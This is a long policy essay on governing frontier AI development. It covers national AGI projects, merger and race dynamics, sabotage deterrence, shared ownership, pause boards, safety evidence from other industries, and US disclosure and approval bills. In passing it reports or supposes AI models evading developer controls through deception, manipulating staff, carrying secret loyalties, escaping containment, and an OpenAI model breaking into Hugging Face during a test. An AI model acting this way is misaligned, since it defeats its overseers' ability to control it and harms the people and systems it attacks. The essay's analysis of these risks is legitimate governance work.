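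*Against Aschenbrenner* objects that Aschenbrenner's argument neglects the option of a pause and is too pessimistic about international cooperation. The objection has some force, because he compares a national project mainly with startups left to themselves. The project would be harder to justify if he compared it with a rule that bound all the companies, or with an agreement with China. He does suggest offering other countries a share of AI's peaceful benefits if they give up their own superintelligence projects, but only under American leadership and after the United States has a clear lead.

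### One Western project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the choice more evenly in *Should there be just one western AGI project*. They expect a merger to reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside one project can compete with each other and regulation could restrain separate companies. A merger would also lose some benefits of competition. Rivals look for faults in one another's systems, and they publish safety research partly to look responsible.

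The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A country with a long lead can pause without being overtaken at the most dangerous stage, between human-level AI and something far more capable. Pooling the companies' chips might lengthen the lead, so going faster now could allow more caution later. But China would also see the merger and might speed up in response.

Suppose that American companies working separately would reach the dangerous stage in 24 months and China in 31, and that a merged project would work 20% faster.

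| Situation | United States arrives | China arrives | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate companies | 24 months | 31 months | 7 months |
| Merger, and China does not react | 20 months | 31 months | 11 months |
| Merger, and China works 15% faster | 20 months | 27 months | 7 months |
| Merger, and China works 25% faster | 20 months | 25 months | 5 months |

If China does not react, the merger gives safety researchers four more months at the stage where their work is most useful. If China works 15% faster, the lead does not grow, and both countries arrive four months sooner with less safety research done. The numbers are invented, but they show how small a reaction would cancel the benefit.

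Hadshar and Davidson name several other ways a merger could backfire. A single project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. And if politicians had justified the merger as the way to beat China, they would find it harder to stop at the crucial moment, even if the merger had lengthened their lead.

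Secrecy could lengthen the American lead even without pooling chips, because Chinese developers learn from American models and methods. ChinaTalk estimates that they would fall several months further behind if they couldn't, which would give the United States more time for safety work. But Chinese officials could not see whether a secret American project had paused, and in Fudenberg and Koh's models that kind of secrecy can prevent a joint slowdown.

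The effect of a merger on theft is also unclear. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and would get the best protection the government can offer. But it would also be the most valuable target in the world, so attacks would probably begin earlier and be more serious. A very large project might also have more employees and buildings to protect than the separate companies did. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger would protect models better against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have a stronger motive. They also think the government could provide or require strong security at several companies. If they are right, Aschenbrenner's security argument supports government help but not necessarily a merger.

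They worry most that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor to check it and would be close to the president. A small group that controlled it could more easily build AI systems with secret loyalties and use them to seize the state. Congress could impose checks and require the project to share its models, but a later government could drop these policies, whereas a company that sells access to its models does so because it would otherwise lose business.

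Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that a merger is "probably net bad", but they are very uncertain and also warn against confidence in the opposite view. Their guess depends on their beliefs that the chance of doom from misaligned AI is below 10% and that regulation will be able to limit racing among Western companies. Someone who thinks a rogue AI is much more likely and regulation is hopeless could accept their analysis and still favour the merger, provided that China did not speed up much. They also think that how well either arrangement is carried out matters more than whether there is one project or several.

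### A target for rivals

A rival might go beyond speeding up its own work and sabotage the government's project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state would have good reason to do this if it saw another reaching for a decisive advantage in AI. It could start with spying and cyberattacks on training runs, then strike the data centres if those failed. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and expect a national crash programme to provoke such sabotage.

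Rivals would be just as tempted to attack a private company that was about to give its country military supremacy, so public ownership does not itself create the danger. But a government that starts a national project reveals its purpose, and if officials gathered the project's researchers and chips in one place, it would be easier to find and attack.

The same threat could conceivably make everyone safer, since neither country gains by racing to build a system that the other will destroy before it is finished. This works only if each country knows roughly how close its rival is to building one. AI progress is much harder to observe than a missile silo, and a government that guesses wrong may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

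### Selling shares to the rival

Bostrom proposes nearly the opposite, an "open global investment" model in which one or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, people and governments everywhere could buy their shares, and the host government would promise not to seize them. He thinks the industry is already fairly close to this. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 brought it closer, but the talk of confiscation made the promise harder to believe.

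Bostrom's argument is partly about fairness. An American national project would exclude 95.8% of humanity from ownership and influence, even if every American had an equal say in it. He compares this with share ownership using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, when one person has everything. If 4.2% of people share something equally and the rest get none, the coefficient is 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates the coefficient for the world's share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92, so by this measure a company with shareholders around the world would be slightly less unequal than a project belonging to all Americans.

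The gap is small, and the second figure is Bostrom's own rough estimate. It also measures who gets the profits better than who makes the decisions. In his example, ordinary shares carry one vote each, and special shares, some of them for founders, carry 1,000. If founders held special shares equal to 1% of all shares and everyone else held ordinary ones, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom offers these numbers only as an illustration and would like votes to be widely spread. But existing founders have little reason to give up control, and either arrangement would leave out most of the world's people, who own few shares or none.

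Bostrom's more important claim is that a rival country with shares in the leading project would be less eager to race against it. Tan's model of two states can be used to test this. In the earlier example, launching first brought a gain of 40. Bostrom suggests that one foreign country might own up to 20% of the company. If China owned 20% of the American project and the United States owned none of China's, the gain from launching first would fall to 30 for each country. If each owned 20% of the other's project, it would fall to 20. The gain would disappear only once each owned 40%.

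That effect is real, but the calculation overstates the proposal's benefits by treating the whole prize as money. Foreign shareholders would receive dividends, but the winning country would keep the military advantage. China would not feel much safer owning a fifth of a company whose systems guided American weapons. Foreign shareholders also depend on the goodwill of the country where the company is based. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central-bank reserves after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Chinese officials would surely expect similar treatment in a crisis. Bostrom suggests spreading data centres across several countries, or giving groups of foreign governments a joint power to switch them off, but it is hard to imagine the Pentagon accepting either for its most important technology.

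He concedes much of this. He writes that shareholding is "certainly not enough" now to make America's rivals give up their own projects, and claims only that it might make those projects a little less urgent. He thinks it might be decisive if everyone recognized that a race would be extremely dangerous. But then a rival would already have a strong reason to stop, and the shares would mainly reassure it that it would not be left with nothing.

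Wide ownership could also make a domestic slowdown harder. Bostrom wants influential people to own shares so that they would defend the company against expropriation, but they would also lose money if the government halted the company's research for a year. His model allows the government to order such a halt, so it depends on officials being willing to defy a very large and well-connected group of investors.

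The model also leaves open whether there would be one company or several. The domestic race would continue if there were several, but to have only one, the host government would have to merge or obstruct the others, much as Aschenbrenner expects, and the remaining company would need close supervision. Bostrom doubts that regulators could keep up if AI advanced very quickly, and he considers placing officials inside the company. The company would then differ from a national project mainly in that private shareholders own it and the government has promised not to take it from them.

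### Brakes for a central project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how the government could centralise AGI development less dangerously, without taking a position on whether it should. The proposal has seven parts: rapid reporting of danger, procedures for pausing, a board with binding powers, independent auditors and risk assessors, a division that follows foreign projects and prepares for diplomacy, research into how to verify an international agreement, and limits on using AI to automate the project's own research.

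The pause procedure is the most detailed of these. Any member of the technical staff who suspected imminent danger could stop a training run at once through a duty officer, whose only job would be to carry out the order. That officer would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, with a written justification due within about an hour. The president could also order a halt.

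The board would normally control the project's pace. The technical teams would need approval from a supermajority of the board before training a model, using it inside the project or giving it access to new systems. For each step, they would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the step is acceptably safe. The board's members would be civilians with expertise in catastrophic AI risk, and an act of Congress would make their decisions binding.

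A national project has one clear advantage in applying such rules, because as the only domestic developer it could keep to one set of limits without losing customers to anyone. Private developers' safety frameworks allow lower standards when a rival is less careful.

The race with foreign rivals remains the weak point. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that fear of adversaries could lead the project to tolerate some risk of catastrophe when its tests were inconclusive, and they often would be. Nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for systems much more advanced than today's, so a board that followed the rules strictly would probably have to stop the project at some point, perhaps for a long time. If Congress gave a board that power and also told the project to reach AGI before China, as the Commission recommended, the two instructions would probably conflict. The outcome would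 then depend largely on who appointed the board's members and whether anyone could dismiss them for stopping the project.

This is why the research on verification may be more important than its place in the list suggests. Hastings-Woodhouse would put this work outside the project's secret core, in a national laboratory where foreign scientists could take part. If the research succeeded, the board could stop without just trusting China to do the same.

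### A public developer that competes

A government could also leave private developers alone and start a more careful AI project of its own. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that "cautious public entry" can make society better off in some environments, perhaps because firms in their model respond to a rival's credible caution by slowing down too.

The earlier game, in which each developer divides its budget between speed and safety, helps show what this requires. Suppose a public developer commits to spending only 10% of its budget on speed, whatever the others do.

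| Developers | Private developers' spending on speed | Chance of doom |
|---|---|---|
| Two private | 33% of budget | 33% |
| Three private | 40% | 40% |
| Two private, one public of equal size | 36% | 33% |
| Two private, one public with ten times the budget | 43% | 26% |

If the public developer replaces one of three private developers, the other two slow down and the chance of doom falls from 40% to 33%. The government could do this by buying a company and making it more careful. If the public developer instead joins two private ones, they hurry slightly more because they have another competitor, and the danger hardly changes. A public developer with ten times their budget makes them hurry even more, but it still reduces the danger because it wins more than half of the time and is careful when it does.

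Gan's model supports a similar warning. With four developers, the prize would have to be eight times what each keeps regardless of the outcome for the others to follow one that slows down, but his baseline prize is only four times that amount. Polborn's model is even less favourable, because a careful newcomer changes nothing in it.

The commitment also has to be believable. Rivals have no reason to slow down if the public developer would speed up as soon as China caught up or a private company outperformed it. A board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes could help, particularly if the law let the board refuse requests to go faster.

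Size is the more immediate obstacle, since private owners hold most of the world's AI computing power. To become the large and careful competitor in the last row of the table, the government would have to buy or commandeer much of that computing power, and the result would be close to a national project.

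## Safety under competition and public ownership in other fields

People who argue that a public developer would be safer assume that competition makes companies careless and that officials would take more care. Frontier AI is too new to test either claim. But economists and political scientists have measured how careful organizations are in other fields where the amount of competition varied, or where public and private owners did the same work.

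### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, so a team that spends longer improving its result risks losing to another. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, measured how this competition affects the quality of the work. Scientists deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records objective measures of each structure's quality.

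The main sample has 16,215 protein structures. Hill and Stein estimated how many citations each team could have expected at the outset, based on facts such as the type of protein and how much other scientists had written about it. They compared promising projects (at the 90th percentile of expected citations) with unpromising ones (at the 10th). Promising projects had about a 10% chance of ending up in a race with another team, compared with 6% for unpromising ones. Teams finished the promising projects about two and a half months sooner, but the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, enough to move a structure from the middle of the field to roughly the bottom quarter.

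Any extra difficulty of working on important proteins seems to explain little of the quality gap, since adjusting for protein size, which predicts difficulty, shrank the gap by only about 10%. Hill and Stein also looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they have less reason to fear a rival. The two groups did equally good work on unpromising proteins, but as the promise of a project rose, quality fell much faster among the scientists who were competing to publish. Hill and Stein attribute 0.4 standard deviations of the quality gap to competition, which they call a conservative estimate. In a separate survey experiment across several sciences, researchers who believed that a project was very competitive planned to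 work faster and make fewer quality checks.

This is good evidence that rewarding scientists for finishing first reduces care, but weaker evidence that working slowly increases it. The structural-genomics groups deposited their results about seven months after collecting the data, while other scientists took about 20 months, largely because they were also writing papers. The study also doesn't show that public ownership helps, since governments fund much of the research at universities too. The groups differed in what their funders rewarded, and a government laboratory ordered to finish first would have the same reason to rush as a university team.

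The harm was also repairable. Later teams solved many of the poor structures again, at about $120,000 each, and recovered most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion.

### Customers who want leniency

Competition can also make firms less careful when none of them gains by being first. New York State requires emissions tests for cars and lets licensed private garages carry them out. Drivers choose the garage, with no say from the people who breathe the exhaust. Most drivers want a pass whatever their car emits, and a garage that keeps a driver happy may earn thousands of dollars a year in repair work.

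In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues examined 28 million of these tests at 11,423 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Each extra competitor, up to about the sixth, made garages more lenient, but by less than the one before. New garages, which had few regular customers, were the most lenient.

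Competition increased leniency significantly more for the cars whose test results were easiest to manipulate, so it is unlikely that pass rates were higher in crowded markets because the cars there were cleaner. Cars built before 1996 take a tailpipe test that a mechanic can cheat, for example by testing a different car, while newer cars take a computerised test that reads faults stored by the car itself. The researchers could not re-test the cars, so they inferred leniency from pass rates. They cite other studies suggesting that garages fraudulently pass between 20% and 50% of the cars that should fail, but those figures cover all cheating, not just the cheating that competition causes.

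Carmakers have cheated on emissions too. Volkswagen fitted devices that detected when a car was being tested and changed how it ran. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes statistical work that links fiercer competition among carmakers to more cheating.

The nearest equivalents of New York garages in AI are the outside auditors that the White House accord requires. If auditors compete for developers' business, a strict auditor could lose clients to a lenient one, and the people the audits protect would not choose the auditor.

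### Nuclear plants in competitive markets

Competition did no visible harm to safety at American nuclear plants. For decades, utilities with regulated prices owned all of the plants. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets, and utilities sold about half of the reactors to independent companies that had to sell power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at the reactors that utilities sold with the change over the same years at those they kept, which removes any trend common to the whole industry.

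The sales changed how a plant earned its money, but they are not a test of public ownership. Although Americans call the sellers "public utilities", private investors owned them, as *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) makes clear.

Safety improved after the sales. The reactors had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer "initiating events", which are unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction. Workers received less radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, but safety improved even though the plants were producing more electricity, which might have been expected to make accidents more frequent. In a summary of the study (2014), Hausman suggests that the market gave owners a reason to be careful. A finished reactor is cheap to run, so every day out of service costs its owner a large profit, and safety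 incidents can lead to long shutdowns. A utility whose regulator lets it recover its costs from customers loses less from a shutdown. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, likewise notes that a monopoly earning a regulated return on its capital may neglect operating efficiency.

Lei and Tsai (2019) challenged the result in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*. After correcting what they saw as problems with the data and methods, they found a much smaller effect on initiating events, and no significant effect when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The two sides disagree about whether safety improved or stayed about the same, but neither found that competition had made it worse.

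Hausman qualifies the finding in three ways that matter for AI. The study measured smaller events that presumably rise and fall with the chance of a catastrophe, but it could not measure that chance directly. The owners' caution also depended on a strong regulator that could close an unsafe plant. Finally, an owner whose plant was about to close permanently might skip repairs because it had few future profits to protect. An AI developer that has fallen behind and is running out of money could be in a similar position.

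Competition therefore rewarded garages for leniency, because their customers gained from a careless test while strangers bore the harm. It rewarded reactor owners for reliability, because even a small failure lost them money. This pattern fits Tsoy's model, in which business customers reward a safer chatbot because its mistakes cost them money. It gives little reason to expect competition to prevent harms that developers and their customers would not feel until too late.

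### When the government is the polluter

Testing the claim that public owners take more care requires comparing public and private organisations that do the same work under the same rules. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares such organisations in the United States, covering 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 larger water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned about 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities. The comparisons adjust for differences such as facility size and the income of the surrounding county.

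| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Breaking clean-air rules in a given year | About 9% more likely |
| Serious or persistent clean-air violations | About 20% more likely |
| Drinking-water health violations | 14% more |
| Failures to test water or report results properly | 29% more |
| Fine after a clean-air violation | About 20% less likely |
| Any punishment after a clean-air violation | 1% less likely (not statistically significant) |
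| Formal action after a drinking-water violation | 3% less likely (not statistically significant) |

The differences are small in absolute terms. For example, about 5% of the power plants and hospitals had a serious clean-air violation in a typical year, and public ownership raised the chance by about one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the clean-air comparison to every large polluter, public facilities still broke the rules slightly more often, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Public facilities may also do harder work, because governments often provide services that no company wants to provide. Most of the public facilities studied belonged to local governments, whose budgets and staff are very unlike those of a national weapons laboratory.

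The results still count against the idea that public ownership generally makes an organisation careful. But Konisky warned that privatisation can bring other problems, such as a loss of accountability, and suggested that stronger incentives and more help for public agencies might also work, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

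Konisky and Teodoro's explanation starts with how companies and public utilities pay to comply with regulations. A company can often pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, especially if its competitors must buy the same equipment. The manager of a public utility may instead have to persuade elected officials to raise charges or taxes.

Punishment is also less useful against a public body. A fine on a city's water utility falls on the residents the regulator is trying to protect, rather than on private owners. A regulator can close a company and expect another to replace it, but it could hardly close the US Navy for polluting a harbour. Regulators may also rely on the agency they are supposed to punish, or see its managers as colleagues.

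A public agency may also have powerful political allies. In the 1970s the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, was building the Tellico Dam in the habitat of an endangered fish. It lost in the Supreme Court, but Congress then exempted the dam from the law protecting the fish. Similar cases had already led the political scientists Wilson and Rachal to conclude in 1977 that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible".

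This problem would be severe for a single national AI project. Halting it would stop all of the country's frontier development, whereas halting one of several private developers leaves the others running. The project's allies would probably include the president and the armed forces.

### The Manhattan Project

Unlike the operators of those power plants and water utilities, the scientists who built the first atomic bomb were trying to beat an enemy. Early in their work, they considered whether the bomb might destroy the world.

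In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested to colleagues at Berkeley that the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen in the air fuse. This would release more heat, and the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, thought this serious enough to cross the country and tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later wrote that it would have been better to submit to the Nazis than to risk ending humanity, and that the work could continue only if calculations ruled out the danger. Hans Bethe soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's reasoning, and further work showed that the air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it.

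Compton, by his own account, treated giving up the bomb as a real option, even though he feared that Germany was ahead. This counts against the idea that rivals in a race always ignore the danger of shared ruin, as the states in Tan's model do.

The checking had serious weaknesses, however. The people who assessed the danger were the ones building the bomb, and secrecy prevented them from consulting outside scientists. The fullest surviving report dates from August 1946, a year after the first test. It found the danger very unlikely but recommended more work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton, reported that he had been willing to accept odds of three in a million. Bethe denied that the calculations had left any such chance. Odds of three in a million would have meant about 7,000 expected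 deaths among the 2.3 billion people then alive, almost none of whom knew of the project.

The physicists were right about the atmosphere, but skilled American weapon designers were badly wrong about a 1954 hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo. They expected it to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

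Congress could not have supplied the missing scrutiny, because very few members knew what they were funding. The project cost about $2 billion, most of which the administration hid in the army's budget. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in military spending, began to ask about a huge plant at Hanford, Washington. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him to stop, and Truman agreed. Stimson told three House leaders about the bomb in February 1944 and a few senators that June. Truman got a full account only after he became president in April 1945.

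Secrecy also hid the state of the race. German officials decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale bomb programme, but the Americans did not find this out until late 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project, but nearly everyone else stayed. The project did not slow down when Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first test went ahead in July. By then the US government wanted the bomb for the war against Japan and for its dealings with the Soviet Union.

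### The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. At least 66 people died. The army did not warn local doctors, who at first treated patients without knowing they had anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB, the security police, took away hospital records.

Two of the city's pathologists secretly kept notes and tissue samples. President Boris Yeltsin, who had led the region's Communist Party in 1979, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson then worked out where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, downwind of the laboratory. Animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away.

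The laboratory belonged to the Soviet biological weapons programme. The United States had given up such weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union joined a treaty banning them, which came into force in 1975, but secretly expanded its programme. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues thought the American renunciation was a trick. The treaty did not provide for inspections, which might have corrected that belief or exposed the Soviet violation.

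Alibek wrote that the accident happened because workers had removed a clogged air filter, nobody recorded this properly, and the next shift started the machinery without one. He was not there, so the details are uncertain.

### Secrecy, rivalry and ownership

These two cases cannot separate the effects of secrecy, state ownership and a feared rival, because both programmes had all three. Other accidents help a little in telling those effects apart.

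If Alibek is right, the leak began with a maintenance mistake that any laboratory could make. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus infected cattle near Pirbright in England, and investigators traced the probable source to leaking drains at a site shared by a government-funded institute and a private company. They published their findings about a month after the outbreak began. The site had no secret weapons programme to protect, so state involvement did not lead to years of denial.

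Democracies have also hidden dangers when they had a rival. In December 1949, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test, the American government deliberately released a large amount of radioactive iodine from Hanford in an effort to learn how to detect Soviet plutonium production. People living downwind did not find out until 1986.

Rivalry best explains why governments started these programmes and kept them going. Secrecy explains more of what went wrong after the Sverdlovsk accident, because it delayed treatment and kept other laboratories from learning about the accident. Ownership matters mostly because a state can enforce secrecy in ways a company cannot. Volkswagen hid its cheating for years but could not stop outside researchers from measuring its cars' exhaust on the road and publishing the results, whereas the KGB could remove the evidence from a hospital. Proposals for an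 AI Manhattan Project would combine rivalry, secrecy and state control again.

### What carries over to AI

The findings about incentives apply best to AI. An AI developer that expects a large reward for being first has much the same reason to skip checks as a biologist who fears that another team will publish first. The effect sizes do not apply, because nobody can convert standard deviations of protein quality into a probability of losing control of an AI system.

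Researchers could study these fields because the harms or errors were frequent. Even in nuclear power, the worst outcome is too rare to study this way. Suppose that 100 reactors run for ten years and that each has a one-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe every year. The chance of no catastrophe in that time is 90%. If competition tripled the danger, the chance would still be 74%, so a clean record would be weak evidence that competition had not raised the danger. Frontier AI provides even less data, since it has a handful of developers and only a few years of history.

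Regulators and companies in these fields could also learn from failure. *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* (Blandford and May, 2012) traces how nuclear safety developed after accidents and near-accidents. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, for example, American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. The damage was local, and most of the people and institutions that needed to respond were unharmed. An AI that escaped human control might leave nobody able to apply the lesson. Unlike a damaged reactor or a cloud of spores, it might also work against attempts to contain it.

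Smaller AI failures could still be instructive, as OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face was in July 2026, but other developers can learn from them only if someone discloses them. Hugging Face could detect that intrusion because it was the victim. If a failure stayed inside a secret government project, no one outside the project would see it.

The fear of igniting the atmosphere is the closest match to the worst AI danger, because a mistake would have been global and final. But Bethe and his colleagues could assess the danger beforehand by comparing the energy that burning air would gain with the energy it would lose, using physics they largely understood. No comparable calculation exists for whether a much more capable AI system would stay under control. A developer that followed Compton's rule and went on only if calculations ruled out catastrophe would have to stop until someone had worked out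 how to do such calculations.

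## Rules that bind every developer

A developer that slows down alone gives up its place in the race, and most of the danger remains because its rivals carry on. In Gan's model of three developers, each spends 50% of its computing power on capability research when there is no limit, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. To measure how much one developer's restraint achieves, Gan limited that share for one developer, let the other two respond, and compared the result with the same limit on all three.

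| Limit on capability research | Rivals' research share if only one developer accepts the limit | Chance of catastrophe if only one accepts it | Chance of catastrophe if it binds all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of computing power | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

When only one developer adopts a limit, the chance of catastrophe falls 27 to 30% as much as it does when the same limit binds everyone. The rivals slow down slightly, but this adds little to the reduction. In the last row, the chance of catastrophe would be about 61% even if the rivals kept their old pace.

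A developer that adopts the 0.06% limit alone also finishes about four years after its rivals, and by Gan's formulas its chance of winning the prize drops from 33% to about 1%. Its expected value falls by about a fifth, even allowing for the smaller risk of catastrophe. If the limit applies to all three developers, each keeps its one-in-three chance of the prize and its expected value more than triples. A company can therefore sincerely want a rule for all developers that it would not follow alone.

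OpenAI's public position fits this pattern. Its document *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the pace of AI should not be left to "any one lab, company, or special interest group". In September 2026 the company backed global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Supporting a bill that limited its own research would be stronger evidence that OpenAI wants such a rule.

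### What the rule has to limit

A rule that binds every developer can still leave most of the danger in place. In a model, Gan raised the share of computing power that every developer spends on safety to 25%. The developers put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe fell only to 53.6%.

That response is extreme because it leaves nothing for customers. The model ignores customers' payments, but real companies need the revenue. The faster race also explains only part of the disappointing result. If developers kept capability research at 50%, Gan's formulas would still give a chance of about 46%, because the old pace was already dangerous.

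In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed a way to prevent that response. Its plan for American regulation would require developers to devote at least 70% of their computing power to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is about 12% under those shares, compared with 40% under a 5% limit on capability research without the extra safety work.

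To keep companies from relabeling capability research as safety research, the AI Futures Project would make them publish the code and results of everything they did with the safety allocation, apart from approved exceptions. A company that used the allocation for capability research would do all the work itself but share the benefit with its competitors. The group still assumes that some of the safety work would advance capabilities, by as much as another 5% of computing power would.

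### When regulation backfires

Gan's model starts from a very dangerous race. *To Regulate or Not*, by The Anh Han and colleagues, examines how the case for regulation changes with the danger and length of the race. Their model is evolutionary, meaning that developers copy whichever behaviour has earned more. Skipping precautions makes a developer faster but exposes it to a setback in which it can lose everything. A race is short if the final prize outweighs what developers earn along the way.

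A simplified version of the short race shows why a rule can help or hurt. Suppose skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. A careless developer wins the whole prize against a careful one, and two developers of the same kind split it.

- If the chance of a setback is below 33%, both developers do better when both are careless, because the prize comes sooner often enough to make up for the setbacks. A safety rule would slow useful work.
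- Between 33% and 78%, both would do better if both were careful, but carelessness spreads because it beats care. A rule helps here.
- Above 78%, careless developers fail so often that care spreads without a rule.

Han and colleagues found that developers in some long races were too cautious and would have been better off if encouraged to take more risks. In a summary for general readers, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) conclude that one rule for all AI races would work badly and that the shortest races most need regulation.

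The low-risk result depends on the simplified race's assumption that developers lose only their winnings in a disaster. If a disaster did 100 times the prize's value in harm to society, care would be better overall once the chance of disaster passed about 0.5%. Developers would still be careless until that chance reached 78%, so a rule would be useful over almost the whole range. The warning about backfiring therefore applies best to AI products whose failures mainly harm their makers.

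### Disclosure and audits

Only American states have passed laws written for frontier developers that are in force or about to take effect. The federal measures are bills, drafts or proposals.

| Measure | What it requires or limits | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
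| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Disclosure and outside verification; power to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards | House bill, under revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A working means of shutdown; government orders to slow or stop | House bill in committee |
| American AI Security Act | Security review before release | House bill in committee |
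| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Senate bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Release, liability and growth in capabilities | Discussion draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence itself; a pause on advanced development | Bill introduced in September 2026 |
| Amodei's aviation-style agency | Release of models that fail outside tests | Company proposal |
| AI Futures Project plans | Computing power, capabilities or estimated risk | Think-tank proposals |

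The state laws make it easier to learn what has gone wrong, and the audits in Illinois will check companies' descriptions of their own precautions, but the laws do not limit how fast anyone develops AI. These measures could support a later limit on speed, which would require outsiders to have access to the companies. But incident reports are a poor way for a company to check whether its rivals have slowed down, because they describe failures rather than the pace of research.

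The penalties are small. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, according to The Paypers. Anthropic took in about $1 million every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

The definition of an incident matters too. The state laws cover cases in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls, but a federal draft in June left them out, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Those incidents are among the most useful to hear about for anyone worried about rogue AI. The draft was broader in another way, because it did not require anyone to have been harmed.

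The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems offered to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to it.

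### Approval before release

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that disclosure was no longer enough and called for an agency like the one that certifies aircraft. Outside experts would test every model trained above a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the model's release. Anthropic published a legislative proposal along these lines and promised to spend money promoting it.

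A compulsory review of fixed length would delay every developer equally, so they would finish in the same order and have the same incentive to race. A strict safety standard would weaken that incentive, because a company gains much less by finishing a model first if it cannot sell one that fails the tests.

But the company could still use an unreleased model internally to build the next one. Amodei's tests would check for that danger, but the power he describes is over deployment. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act goes further by placing government evaluators inside companies to test models before both internal use and release.

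An approval system also needs enough skilled staff. Under the American AI Security Act, the National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a similar deadline in another proposal because an overworked agency would end up letting everything through. If there were no deadline, though, officials could delay a model indefinitely without having to justify a refusal.

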